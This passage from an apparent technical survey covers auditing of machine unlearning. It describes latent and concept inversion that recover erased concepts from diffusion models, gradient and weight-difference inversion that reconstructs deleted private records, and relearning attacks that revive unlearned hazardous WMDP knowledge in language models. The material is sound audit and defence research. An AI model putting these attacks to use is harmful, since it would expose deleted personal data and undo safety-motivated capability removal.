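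More favourable guarantees exist for special cases. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, use a network's initial weights as well as its final ones. They prove that, if the network is wide enough, an exact solution approximately recovers all the training data with high probability. The proof covers two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and assumes that every example has the same known length. Knowing this length is some of the prior knowledge that Refael and colleagues exclude.

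An auditor also needs to know how often a match would occur by chance. UnlearnGuard produces many candidates and keeps the best match, so one of them may resemble a deleted "3" because handwritten threes look alike. Comparing the same candidates with threes that were never in the training set would show how much similarity to expect by chance, and the matches for deleted images should be clearly better than that.

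### Searching for an erased concept's embedding

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion are usually diffusion models. Training adds random noise ε to a compressed image z₀ to produce z_t and teaches a network ε_θ to predict the noise from z_t, the step t and a text condition c. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise z_T and removes the predicted noise step by step. Concept erasure modifies the model so that a prompt such as "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" no longer produces that style.

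Concept inversion looks for another way to ask for the style. The auditor takes some example paintings, freezes the model and searches for the embedding v of an invented word that minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

over the examples, noise levels and random noise. If prompts with the invented word then produce Van Gogh's style, the erasure may only have disabled his name. Pham and colleagues introduced this test for erased models in 2023.

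Finding an embedding that makes the model generate an erased concept doesn't by itself show that the model remembered it. Researchers originally developed this kind of search to give a generator a word for an object it had never encountered, such as a user's own toy. An embedding can describe something new by combining features the model already has. A failed search is also ambiguous, because some erasure methods train the model to resist adversarial prompts or embeddings.

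### Searching for the noise behind an image

Latent inversion searches for the starting noise from which the model generates a given image. It uses DDIM, a sampling method that adds no randomness after the start, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. Each generation step can be rearranged as

z_t = a_t z_{t−1} + b_t ε_θ(z_t, t, c),

where a_t and b_t are known numbers. The auditor knows z_{t−1} and wants z_t, but z_t appears on both sides. Standard DDIM inversion uses z_{t−1} in place of z_t inside the network. This introduces small errors that build up, especially without a prompt.

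In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the prompt empty, which avoids the connection between words and images that erasure usually targets. At each step, they adjust z_t by gradient descent until the two sides of the equation nearly agree. They then use the same erased model to generate a picture from the final noise, and a classifier checks whether the concept is present.

They compared this with Pham and colleagues' concept inversion on two erasure methods. ESD retrains the model to treat the forbidden prompt as a neutral one, and STEREO aims to withstand adversarial attacks:

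| Erased concept | ESD, concept inversion | ESD, latent inversion | STEREO, concept inversion | STEREO, latent inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 8% | 60% | 4% | 46% |
| Nudity | 75% | 86% | 17% | 97% |
| Tench (a fish) | 40% | 64% | 2% | 66% |

For nudity, latent inversion had an average success rate of 91.7% across eight erasure methods, compared with 57.5% for the best text-based attack. None of five text-based attacks ever recovered any of three celebrities' faces from STEREO models, while latent inversion recovered Taylor Swift's face in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert's in 64% and Elon Musk's in 46%.

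The two searches, however, receive very different amounts of information. Concept inversion has to fit what the examples share into a word embedding. Latent inversion starts from the picture it tries to regenerate, and the noise it finds contains as many numbers as the compressed picture. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), which includes latent inversion among its tests of erasure, notes that the inverted noise inherently preserves information about the concept. A successful reconstruction may therefore come from information in the input picture rather than in the model.

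### Recovering Taylor Swift from an untrained network

An extreme case shows how this can happen. Imagine a network that always predicts zero noise. Inversion then just multiplies the image by a_t at every step and ends with

z_T = √ᾱ_T · z₀,

where ᾱ_t is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. The supposed noise is a faint copy of the picture. Generation reverses each multiplication and returns the original exactly, although this network has learned nothing.

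Xiang and colleagues found that real untrained networks can behave similarly. They ran several versions of the search on a diffusion network with random weights:

| Search | Van Gogh's style "recovered" | Taylor Swift "recovered" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| Adjusting each step until both sides agree | 60% | 88% |
| The same, starting from a partly noised image | 28% | 60% |
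| The same, with an energy penalty (TINA+) | 0% | 0% |

The energy penalty detects faint copies by their size. If z_t is a genuine mixture of image and noise with D coordinates, its expected squared length is

m_t = ᾱ_t‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t)D.

In the zero-noise example, the squared length is ᾱ_t‖z₀‖², which is far too small at high noise levels. TINA+ penalises any z_t whose squared length is more than ten standard deviations below m_t. The earlier version, TINA, lacked this penalty, so its successes are weaker evidence.

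The untrained network is a valuable control, but it can't replace a reference model retrained on millions of pictures, none of them of Taylor Swift. The untrained network can't draw anything, whereas the retrained model could still draw faces, hair and stage lighting, and suitable noise might lead it to combine them into her likeness. The energy penalty rules out faint copies, but not this possibility.

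Some of the results make the worry more serious. For churches, TINA+ succeeded 78% to 94% of the time against all eight erasure methods tested, although those methods change the model in quite different ways. Xiang and colleagues conclude that every method left the concept intact, but the results would look the same if the search could reproduce almost any picture with a competent generator. The target pictures also came from the original Stable Diffusion model, which probably made them easier for its modified versions to reproduce.

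Xiang and colleagues also found that the optimised noises didn't group by concept, but the activations they produced inside an erased model did. This doesn't settle the question either, because noise that produces an image of a church and noise that produces an image of a fish should cause different activations in any working generator.

The most informative control would be a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. This is impractical for Stable Diffusion, but researchers could train a small diffusion model on a labelled dataset, unlearn one class from a copy of it, train another model without that class, and run the same search on all three.

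For a large generator, an auditor could use pictures that can't have been in the training data, such as new photographs of people who have never appeared online. A face-matching system would replace the celebrity detector. If TINA+ reproduces these strangers' faces from the erased model as often as Taylor Swift's, her reappearance is not evidence that the model retains information about her. If it reproduces hers much more often, and the photographs of her and the strangers are of similar quality, the erased model probably still contains something specific to her.

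## Reconstructing deleted records from gradients and weight changes

An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after unlearning can subtract one set from the other. If the unlearning method worked by reversing a record's effect on the weights, the difference contains information about that record, and the auditor can sometimes reconstruct the record from it. The techniques come from research on federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals or phones train a shared model by computing gradients on their own data and sending only the gradients to a central server. Reconstructing the data from a gradient is called gradient inversion.

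### Dividing one gradient by another

A single linear neuron computes z = w·x + b from an input x. Let δ, the error, be the derivative of the loss L with respect to z. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the input. For example, if the input is x = (2, −1, 3) and the error is δ = 0.5, the weight gradient is δx = (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (2, −1, 3). This requires no search and no knowledge of what the data look like, but it fails if the error is zero.

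Training usually averages gradients over a batch of examples, which mixes the inputs. If a second input, (5, 2, 0), with error 1 is added, the average weight gradient becomes (3, 0.75, 0.75) and the average bias gradient becomes 0.75. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then gives (4, 1, 1), a weighted average of the two inputs that matches neither of them.

### Matching gradients in deep networks

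In a deep network, dividing the gradients of a later layer returns that layer's input, which is a hidden activation. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker starts with a random input x′ and label y′, computes their gradient, and adjusts both to minimise

‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²,

where g is the observed gradient. In 2020, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two gradients. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so that the search favours images that look natural.

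Text is harder to reconstruct because tokens are discrete. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that Zhu and colleagues recovered part of the training text from BERT. A later method, LAMP, alternates gradient descent with random changes to the tokens and uses a second language model to favour plausible text.

### Recovering images from large batches

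Gradient matching gets worse as batches grow, because many combinations of images can produce similar average gradients. A malicious server can avoid this ambiguity by choosing the weights of the model it sends out. Suppose both inputs in the earlier example activate neuron A, but only the second activates neuron B. B's average gradients are (2.5, 1, 0) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Subtracting them from A's leaves (0.5, −0.25, 0.75) and 0.25, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the first input, (2, −1, 3). This works only if the two neurons pass back the same error, which the server can ensure by setting the next layer's weights.

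*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole batches. It gives all the neurons in a layer the same weights but different biases, so each neuron has its own activation threshold. If only one image falls between two neighbouring thresholds, subtraction isolates it. In a convolutional network, this gives the image's activations at that layer. ARES then reconstructs the image from those activations by looking for one that can be described with few frequency components, as most natural images can.

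The table gives their results on ImageNet for a four-layer convolutional network. FedLeak is a gradient-matching attack from 2025, and RtF is a 2022 attack that also sets the weights. PSNR measures image quality in decibels. At 20 dB the typical pixel error is 10% of the full range, and at 40 dB it is 1%.

| Batch size | FedLeak | RtF | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.1 dB | 16.6 dB | 104.9 dB |
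| 64 | 19.0 dB | 15.2 dB | 90.7 dB |
| 256 | No recognisable images | 14.9 dB | 41.6 dB |

An average in decibels can hide failed reconstructions. If half the images are reconstructed at 100 dB and the other half at 10 dB, the average is still 55 dB.

ARES is a serious threat to federated learning, but it is of little use in an audit of unlearning because the auditor receives a model that somebody else has already trained. The attack requires the server to set the weights before anyone computes the gradient.

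### Recovering text from large batches

*DAGER* (2024) recovers text without changing the model. It uses the gradient of a weight matrix in an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens. Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors entering the layer. If the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has coordinates, the columns span only part of the vector space, and the vectors of tokens outside the batch almost never lie in that part.

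Suppose a batch contains two tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Every weighted sum of these has a third coordinate equal to the sum of the first two. A token with the vector (1, 1, 0) fails this test, so it wasn't in the batch. The full method has two steps:

1. Test every token in the vocabulary at every position against the gradient of the first attention layer, and keep those that pass.
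2. Build sequences from left to right. Add each surviving token in turn, compute the vector that would enter the second attention layer, and keep the sequence if that vector passes the same test on the second layer's gradient.

The table shows word overlap with the original text (ROUGE-1, out of 100) for batches of film reviews:

| Model | Coordinates per vector | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
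|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

DAGER fails on GPT-2 when the number of tokens approaches or exceeds 768, the length of the model's vectors. Larger models have longer vectors, so they leak more. LAMP scored only 6.8 on GPT-2 with a batch of eight. DAGER is weaker on BERT, scoring 37.1 at the same batch size, because every vector depends on the whole text and the attacker can't build sequences one token at a time.

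*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) treats the batch gradient as a sum of a few signals from a very large set of possible ones. Li and Li report recovering meaningful text from batches of up to 128 in tests across several model families and five languages. *TIGER* (2026), another recent method for transformers, optimises a distance to the subspace of embeddings.

In a DAGER test more relevant to unlearning, the attacker saw only the total weight change after ten passes over a batch of 16 reviews, and the attack still scored 95.4 on GPT-2. A short run of gradient ascent on a few deleted texts might therefore expose them too. If the unlearning method also trains on retained texts, their tokens add to the span, and DAGER's span check could stop working.

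### Subtracting two linear models

Reconstruction from a weight change is easiest to follow in linear regression, where it works even after perfect unlearning. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, consider an attacker who has the weights β of the original model and the weights β′ of a model fully retrained without one record, with features x and target y. Let C be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the original records, plus a constant times the identity matrix if training penalises large weights. The two sets of weights satisfy

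Cβ = Σ yᵢxᵢ and (C − xxᵀ)β′ = Σ yᵢxᵢ − yx.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C(β − β′) = (y − x·β′)x.

The right-hand side is the deleted record's features multiplied by a single unknown number, the retrained model's error on that record. Most linear models include a constant feature equal to 1, so the entry for that feature equals the error, and the attacker can divide by it to recover the other features.

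For example, three records have feature values 0, 1 and 2 and targets 0, 1 and 5. The best-fitting line has slope 2.5 and intercept −0.5. Without the third record, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so β − β′ = (1.5, −0.5). C has rows (5, 3) and (3, 3), so C(β − β′) = (6, 3). Dividing by the last entry, 3, gives (2, 1), so the deleted record's feature value was 2. The last entry is also the retrained model's error on that record. The model predicts 2, so the target was 2 + 3 = 5.

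A real attacker doesn't know C but can estimate it from public records of similar people. With this estimate, Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly from models that predict income from US census data. Membership inference on linear models trained on the same data did little better than chance. Requesting deletion can therefore expose a person whose record was safe in the original model.

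They extend the attack to other models with the approximation

n·H(θ′ − θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(x; θ),

where θ and θ′ are the original and retrained weights, n is the number of training records, ℓ is the loss on one record and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The attacker estimates H from public data and then inverts the resulting gradient. For classifiers, the gradient also reveals the deleted record's label, because only the correct class has a negative bias gradient.

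Bertran and colleagues compared their reconstructions with two baselines: the average public record and the public record whose prediction changed most after the deletion. Their attack clearly beat both on images. It did only about as well as the second baseline when the model was an income classifier using a support vector machine with randomly generated features, so a good match in that case could come from public data alone.

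### Unlearning inversion in deep networks

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the weight difference as an estimate of the deleted record's gradient. The attacker is a company that hosts the model and receives the versions from before and after unlearning. It uses the method of Geiping and colleagues to search for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the difference. The search compares directions by cosine similarity, which suits this task because the attacker doesn't know how large the unlearning step was.

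They trained classifiers on 80% of each dataset, then fine-tuned them on private images from the other 20%. To unlearn an image approximately, they computed its gradient on the model from before fine-tuning and added a multiple of that gradient to the fine-tuned weights. To unlearn it exactly, they repeated the fine-tuning without that image.

After approximate unlearning, the main object was recognisable in the reconstructions. This test favours the attack because the weight difference is, by construction, a multiple of one gradient. When 128 images were unlearned at once, a few reconstructions were recognisable, but most images in large batches were hard to recover.

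Exact unlearning generally prevented clear reconstructions. But when the private training set had only eight images, exact and approximate unlearning leaked about equally. The average LPIPS, a measure of visual difference (lower is more alike), was 0.34 after exact unlearning and 0.32 after approximate unlearning. The best single reconstruction, with an LPIPS of 0.02, came from exact unlearning.

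Hu and colleagues attribute the difficulty with larger sets to randomness in retraining, which changes the weights in ways unrelated to the deleted image. The missing Hessian probably also contributes. A retrained model settles at a new optimum, so the weight difference is approximately the gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian, and this product can point in quite a different direction from the gradient.

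### Inferring the deleted class from outputs

An ordinary user who can only query the two models may still learn which class the deleted images belonged to. The attack by Hu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start from random noise and adjust it, using only the original model's outputs, until the model assigns it to a chosen class with over 99.9% confidence. Make ten such images for each class.
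2. Give the same images to the unlearned model.
3. Choose the class whose images lost the most confidence.

They tested this on a ten-class dataset with about 50 private training images per class. The table shows how often the attack named the right class, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time:

| Share of the class removed | Approximate unlearning | Exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% |
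| 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, one per class. This attack can detect the removal of all or part of a class. The attack by Zheng and colleagues needs only the unlearned model, but it targets classes that are missing entirely.

### Hiding the weight change

Hu and colleagues tried three ways for a provider to disguise the difference before releasing the unlearned model. One adds noise to the unlearning gradient, one deletes the least important weights, and one fine-tunes the model on 100 further images. The table gives the accuracy as a share of the undefended unlearned model's:

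| Defence | LPIPS of reconstructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, moderate | 0.49 | 93% |
| Deleting 80% of weights | 0.48 | 83% |
| Deleting 90% of weights | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 0.50 | 117% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |

The paper concludes that these defences greatly reduce the model's usefulness, but moderate fine-tuning improved it. The safety threshold is a bigger problem, because Hu and colleagues treat an image as protected at an LPIPS of about 0.5 or above, yet they could make out the outline of a cat in a reconstruction that scored 0.56.

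Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, start with a stronger attack. Many unlearning methods train on retained data while raising the loss on the forget set, so the weight change is roughly

Δθ ≈ η(α·g_f − g_r),

where g_f and g_r are the gradients on forgotten and retained data, η is the step size and α is the weight given to forgetting. Their attacker computes gradients for 100 training images on both models. Directions that are prominent in the unlearned model's gradients probably come from retained data, so the attacker removes them from Δθ. What remains should be closer to g_f.

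The WARP defence moves the weights without changing the model's predictions. For example, a ReLU neuron might multiply its input by 2 and the next layer might multiply the result by 3, so positive inputs are multiplied by 6 overall. Changing the two weights to 4 and 1.5 has the same effect, but the weights have moved for a reason unrelated to the deleted record. WARP chooses changes of this kind that move the weights further from their original values and shrink the gradients on the forget set. One version allows movement only in directions that barely affect the model's activations on retained data.

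Maheri and colleagues tested the WARP defence on ImageNet models that had unlearned one image with NegGrad+, against an attacker who knew the image's label. WARP lowered the PSNR of the reconstructions from 10.7 to 7.4 dB. These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 29% and 43% of the full range, so the reconstructions were poor even without the defence. Maheri and colleagues report a 45% reduction in quality, but they divide the drop by the defended score. Dividing by the undefended score gives 31%, though neither percentage means much because PSNR is a logarithmic scale.

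WARP also weakened membership inference, though by amounts that varied widely between unlearning methods. An attacker with both sets of weights saw its score, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, fall from 0.659 to 0.533 for one method but only from 0.721 to 0.705 for SalUn.

An attacker may be able to undo simple rescalings. In a ReLU network, for example, the attacker could scale every neuron's incoming weights to the same length in both models before subtracting. Maheri and colleagues separately evaluate an attack designed to account for such symmetries, and the reconstruction scores above don't include its results.

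### Using the weight change in an audit

A successful reconstruction from two model versions is evidence that the update concerned the record the provider claims to have deleted. Such a reconstruction is a privacy leak, but it does not prove that the unlearned model retains the record, because the linear regression attack works even after full retraining. The leak matters most if the provider once published the original weights.

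As with stored embeddings, an auditor who already has the deleted record doesn't need inversion. They can compute the record's gradient on the original model and measure its cosine similarity to the weight change, correcting for the Hessian if the provider retrained. They can then use similar records that the provider did not delete as a baseline. If a deleted photograph of a dog matches the weight change no better than other photographs of dogs, the test hasn't identified the photograph. Inversion can still measure what an outsider could learn from the weight change.

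Even a clear match does not show how much of the record's influence the provider removed. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so a provider could add one thousandth of the appropriate gradient and produce the same match, apart from rounding errors, while leaving the record almost as influential as before.

A failed reconstruction is ambiguous too. The provider may have ignored the request, but it may also have retrained from a new random start, deleted many records together or disguised the update to protect the person who asked for deletion. Disguises such as WARP also make the update harder for an honest auditor to check. To allow an audit, the provider could give the auditor the undisguised unlearned weights in confidence and publish only the disguised ones. The auditor would still have to confirm that the two versions make the same predictions.

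### Measuring how strongly a model reacts to the data

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TruVRF*, use gradients to check unlearning without reconstructing anything. They train a model a little further on chosen data and measure how far the weights move:

sensitivity = Σ |θ − θ′| / α,

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after this extra training and α is the learning rate. A model that has already learned from the data needs to change less. Sensitivity to a class also rises as the number of its examples in the training data falls.

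Their auditor is a company that supplied the training data and receives both versions of the model. TruVRF has a separate test for each of three kinds of dishonest provider:

| What the provider does | Test | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the request | Compare sensitivity to the class before and after unlearning | Over 90% accuracy |
| Deletes only some of the records | Convert the rise in sensitivity into a number of records | Estimates off by 4.8% to 8.2% |
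| Deletes other records of the same class | Compare the unlearned model's sensitivity to the requested records and to unseen ones | About 90% accuracy |

To calibrate the second test, the auditor trains several models on different numbers of photographs from the class and measures how sensitivity changes. If removing 100 photographs raises sensitivity by 0.2 on average, a rise of 1.0 suggests that the provider removed about 500.

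The comparison with unseen records is the most useful for testing whether the unlearned model still contains the data, because it doesn't rely on the original model. The unseen records replace a reference model retrained without the data. If the records requested for deletion change the model much less than new ones do, the model has probably kept some of their information.

Equal or higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of removal. Zhou and colleagues also tested random relabelling and note that it increases sensitivity. Training on wrong labels raises the model's loss on those records' correct labels, which then produce large gradients regardless of what the earlier layers still encode. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a model unlearned with random labels kept almost all of its probe accuracy on the forgotten class.

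A dishonest provider who deleted nothing could also pass the first test by adding a little noise to the weights, if the noise happened to raise sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues' example threshold for deciding that a provider ignored the request is a change in sensitivity of less than 1%, but they found that adding noise changed it by 3.9% and deleting some weights changed it by 3.7%. They describe sensitivity as robust because these changes are small. Measuring several classes would help to expose the manipulation, since real unlearning should raise sensitivity mainly for the class in the request.

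## Checking the result against relearning

If a decoder can recover "Tromsø" from an unlearned model's activations, the information is still there, but this doesn't show that the model can use it. A decoder may also recover nothing because it is too weak. Relearning is a second test that doesn't need a decoder. The auditor briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether forgotten knowledge comes back.

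### Outputs change before representations do

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. Soon the models rarely produced the other three, which had made up half of their expansions before fine-tuning. But when one of the dropped expansions appeared in the prompt, the models continued to treat it as equivalent to the three that were kept for orders of magnitude more training steps.

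The number of training steps needed to suppress the outputs was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The number needed to lose the internal representation was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first number and quadruples the second. If unlearning behaves the same way, a run that takes small steps and stops once the answers disappear will leave most representations intact. But Luo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning without a forgetting loss, so methods such as RMU that act directly on activations may behave differently.

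### Testing facts the auditor did not reteach

If an auditor fine-tunes a model on Ines Falk's biography and the model then names her birthplace, the fine-tuning may have taught it the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V, so that nobody could infer the facts in V from those in T. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. If unlearning hid both groups in the same way, training on T may expose V as well, but it can't teach the model the facts in V.

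They applied this to Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The model learned a fourth set, random birth years for invented people, through fine-tuning. T had 628 questions and V had 157. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%.

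Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. For the invented birth years, it was also high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that had never learned the birth years, it reached at most 31.2% on V. So if the original model scored close to 100%, a model with a recovery rate below 35% does barely better than one that never learned the facts. The correction matters less for facts from pretraining. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%. With guessing at 25%, the residual score would be (70 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 0.82.

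Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, but the difference is a reason for caution about TOFU, where the model also learns about fictitious authors through fine-tuning. A method that passes on TOFU may still fail on knowledge from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects facts known to remain in the model. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birth years and was 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on T brought accuracy on V back up to 83%. They acknowledge that the test could still miss facts if the unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the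 network.

Other attacks support Deeb and Roger's main finding. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of leading unlearning methods. Łucki and colleagues attacked models that had unlearned WMDP, with various levels of access, and some of their attacks used small amounts of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger cite the study as evidence that current methods are vulnerable to attacks that would fail if the information were gone.

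### Running a fair test

The retrained reference needs the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model, as in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. The auditor can then compute a residual score from the three models' accuracy on the held-out facts. Without the reference, correct answers from guessing or from learning the answer style would look like revived knowledge.

The search for settings also has to be the same. Deeb and Roger trained at six learning rates, with six passes through T at each, and reported the highest accuracy on V after any pass. Selecting the highest score inflates the result, as picking a decoder's best layer does, and may be why the model that had never learned the birth years scored above 25%. The auditor should choose the settings on a third group of facts.

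The fine-tuning data and the optimiser can change the verdict:

- *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared relearning on forgotten texts, on retained texts and on both. The mixture recovered the most for every unlearning method, and some models that seemed robust to retained texts alone gave back most of the forgotten content when forgotten texts were added.
- *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) designed methods to slow relearning under plain gradient descent. On an image generator, they were about as vulnerable as existing methods when the attacker used Adam, a standard optimiser.

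The gain from relearning is a poor measure of how much knowledge remained, because a model that never forgot anything would show no gain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that start with nearly the same accuracy on forgotten facts and measures their accuracy on held-out facts after relearning.

A model can also resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B models that had unlearned WMDP. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points. Models whose internals had also changed greatly on general text regained little because their general abilities had collapsed. A relearning test should therefore include a test of general performance.

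### Which collapses are reversible

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* combines relearning with several measures of how much a model has changed internally. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. PCA similarity compares the main direction before and after unlearning. Mean PCA distance measures how far the average activation has moved along the top two directions, averaged over layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is close to 1 when two models' activations have nearly the same structure. Fisher information uses squared gradients to measure how sensitive the loss is to each weight.

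The experiments mainly used Yi-6B, which unlearned scientific abstracts and code, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which unlearned mathematics problems. After a single unlearning request, the internal measures barely changed and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. In some cases, little accuracy had been lost. For example, at the lowest learning rate, NPO reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set by less than three percentage points.

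A hundred requests in a row did far more damage. These are the results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, whose original accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Each cell gives the value after unlearning and then after relearning:

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Mean PCA distance, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
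| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

The relearning in this table used the forget set itself, so the forget-set scores reflect both revived knowledge and new learning. The paper suggests that some models ended up above their original accuracy because unlearning had helped them learn better features. A simpler explanation is that they had just been trained on the test material again. The retain-set scores are better evidence of suppression, because accuracy on the retained texts rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, and fine-tuning on the forgotten texts could hardly have retaught all of them.

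At the highest learning rate, the large PCA distance correctly predicted that relearning would fail, but the model had also lost everything it was supposed to keep. The distance therefore separates damaged models from recoverable ones. It doesn't show whether a working model has deleted the targeted information, especially without a retrained reference model to indicate how far the activations should move.

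The paper found one candidate for lasting, targeted removal. It combined gradient ascent and retain-set training with WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Retain-set accuracy also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. In a milder run, relearning on retained texts raised forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. The paper calls this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", which is reasonable because neither run included any forgotten text in the relearning data, and 10% of the forget set had been enough to restore performance in the main experiments.

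### Restoring internal features

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, try to bring forgotten knowledge back by editing activations instead of weights. They took an image classifier pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K dataset, fine-tuned it on ten classes and applied 12 unlearning methods to one of them. Their test works as follows:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, to find features specific to the forgotten class.
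2. Run an image of that class through the original and unlearned models.
3. At one layer of the unlearned model, replace the value u of each of these features with u + 10(o − u), where o is its value in the original model.
4. Run the remaining layers. If the classifier now recognises the class, count the information as suppressed rather than deleted.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration at the ninth of 12 layers. Before restoration, none of these models scored above 9.5%. Bad-T trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher on the forget set, and EU-K resets the last few layers and retrains them on the retain set.

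| Method | Birds (CIFAR-10) | Gas pumps (ImageNette) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the retain set | 99.6% | 84.8% |
| Random labels | 100% | 82.8% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 0.5% |
| SalUn | 72.8% | 97.1% |
| UNSIR | 86.7% | 51.6% |
| Bad-T | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress information. They attribute the high scores after retraining to the starting point, a pretrained network that already had useful features for these classes. If so, high scores for the other methods don't show that those methods failed to remove what fine-tuning had added.

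The factor of 10 is another problem. If a feature is 0 in the unlearned model and 2 in the original, the edit sets it to 20, so the auditor inserts a much stronger bird signal than the original model produced. The test then shows that the later layers respond to the signal, not that the unlearned model can still produce it. Inserting the same features when the input is a photograph of a dog would be a useful control. If the classifier labels the dogs as birds, the inserted features are causing the label.

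EU-K's score of 0% doesn't show that the information was deleted either. The method leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so a new probe might still detect birds there. The reset layers may simply no longer respond to the original model's features.

### Removal that withstands relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model can match the retrained reference's outputs and still retain what it was supposed to forget. They trained one model on English and Korean text and a reference on the English text alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the reference's output probabilities, one starting as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students closely matched the reference's outputs, but when fine-tuned on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the reference did. The randomly initialized student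 learned it about as slowly as the reference.

This suggests that a developer could make unlearning last by applying an ordinary unlearning method and then training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs. The fresh model learns what those outputs express but doesn't inherit the old weights. In some of the tests by Lee, Foote and colleagues, such models relearned the material almost as slowly as the reference model.

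Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also propose UNDO, which only partly erases the old weights:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, α controls how much of the old model to erase and β scales the noise. The damaged model then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it performs well again. A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute for retraining.

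The results on WMDP were less impressive. UNDO slowed relearning on a two-billion-parameter model, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they used too little data for the repair, only 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining.

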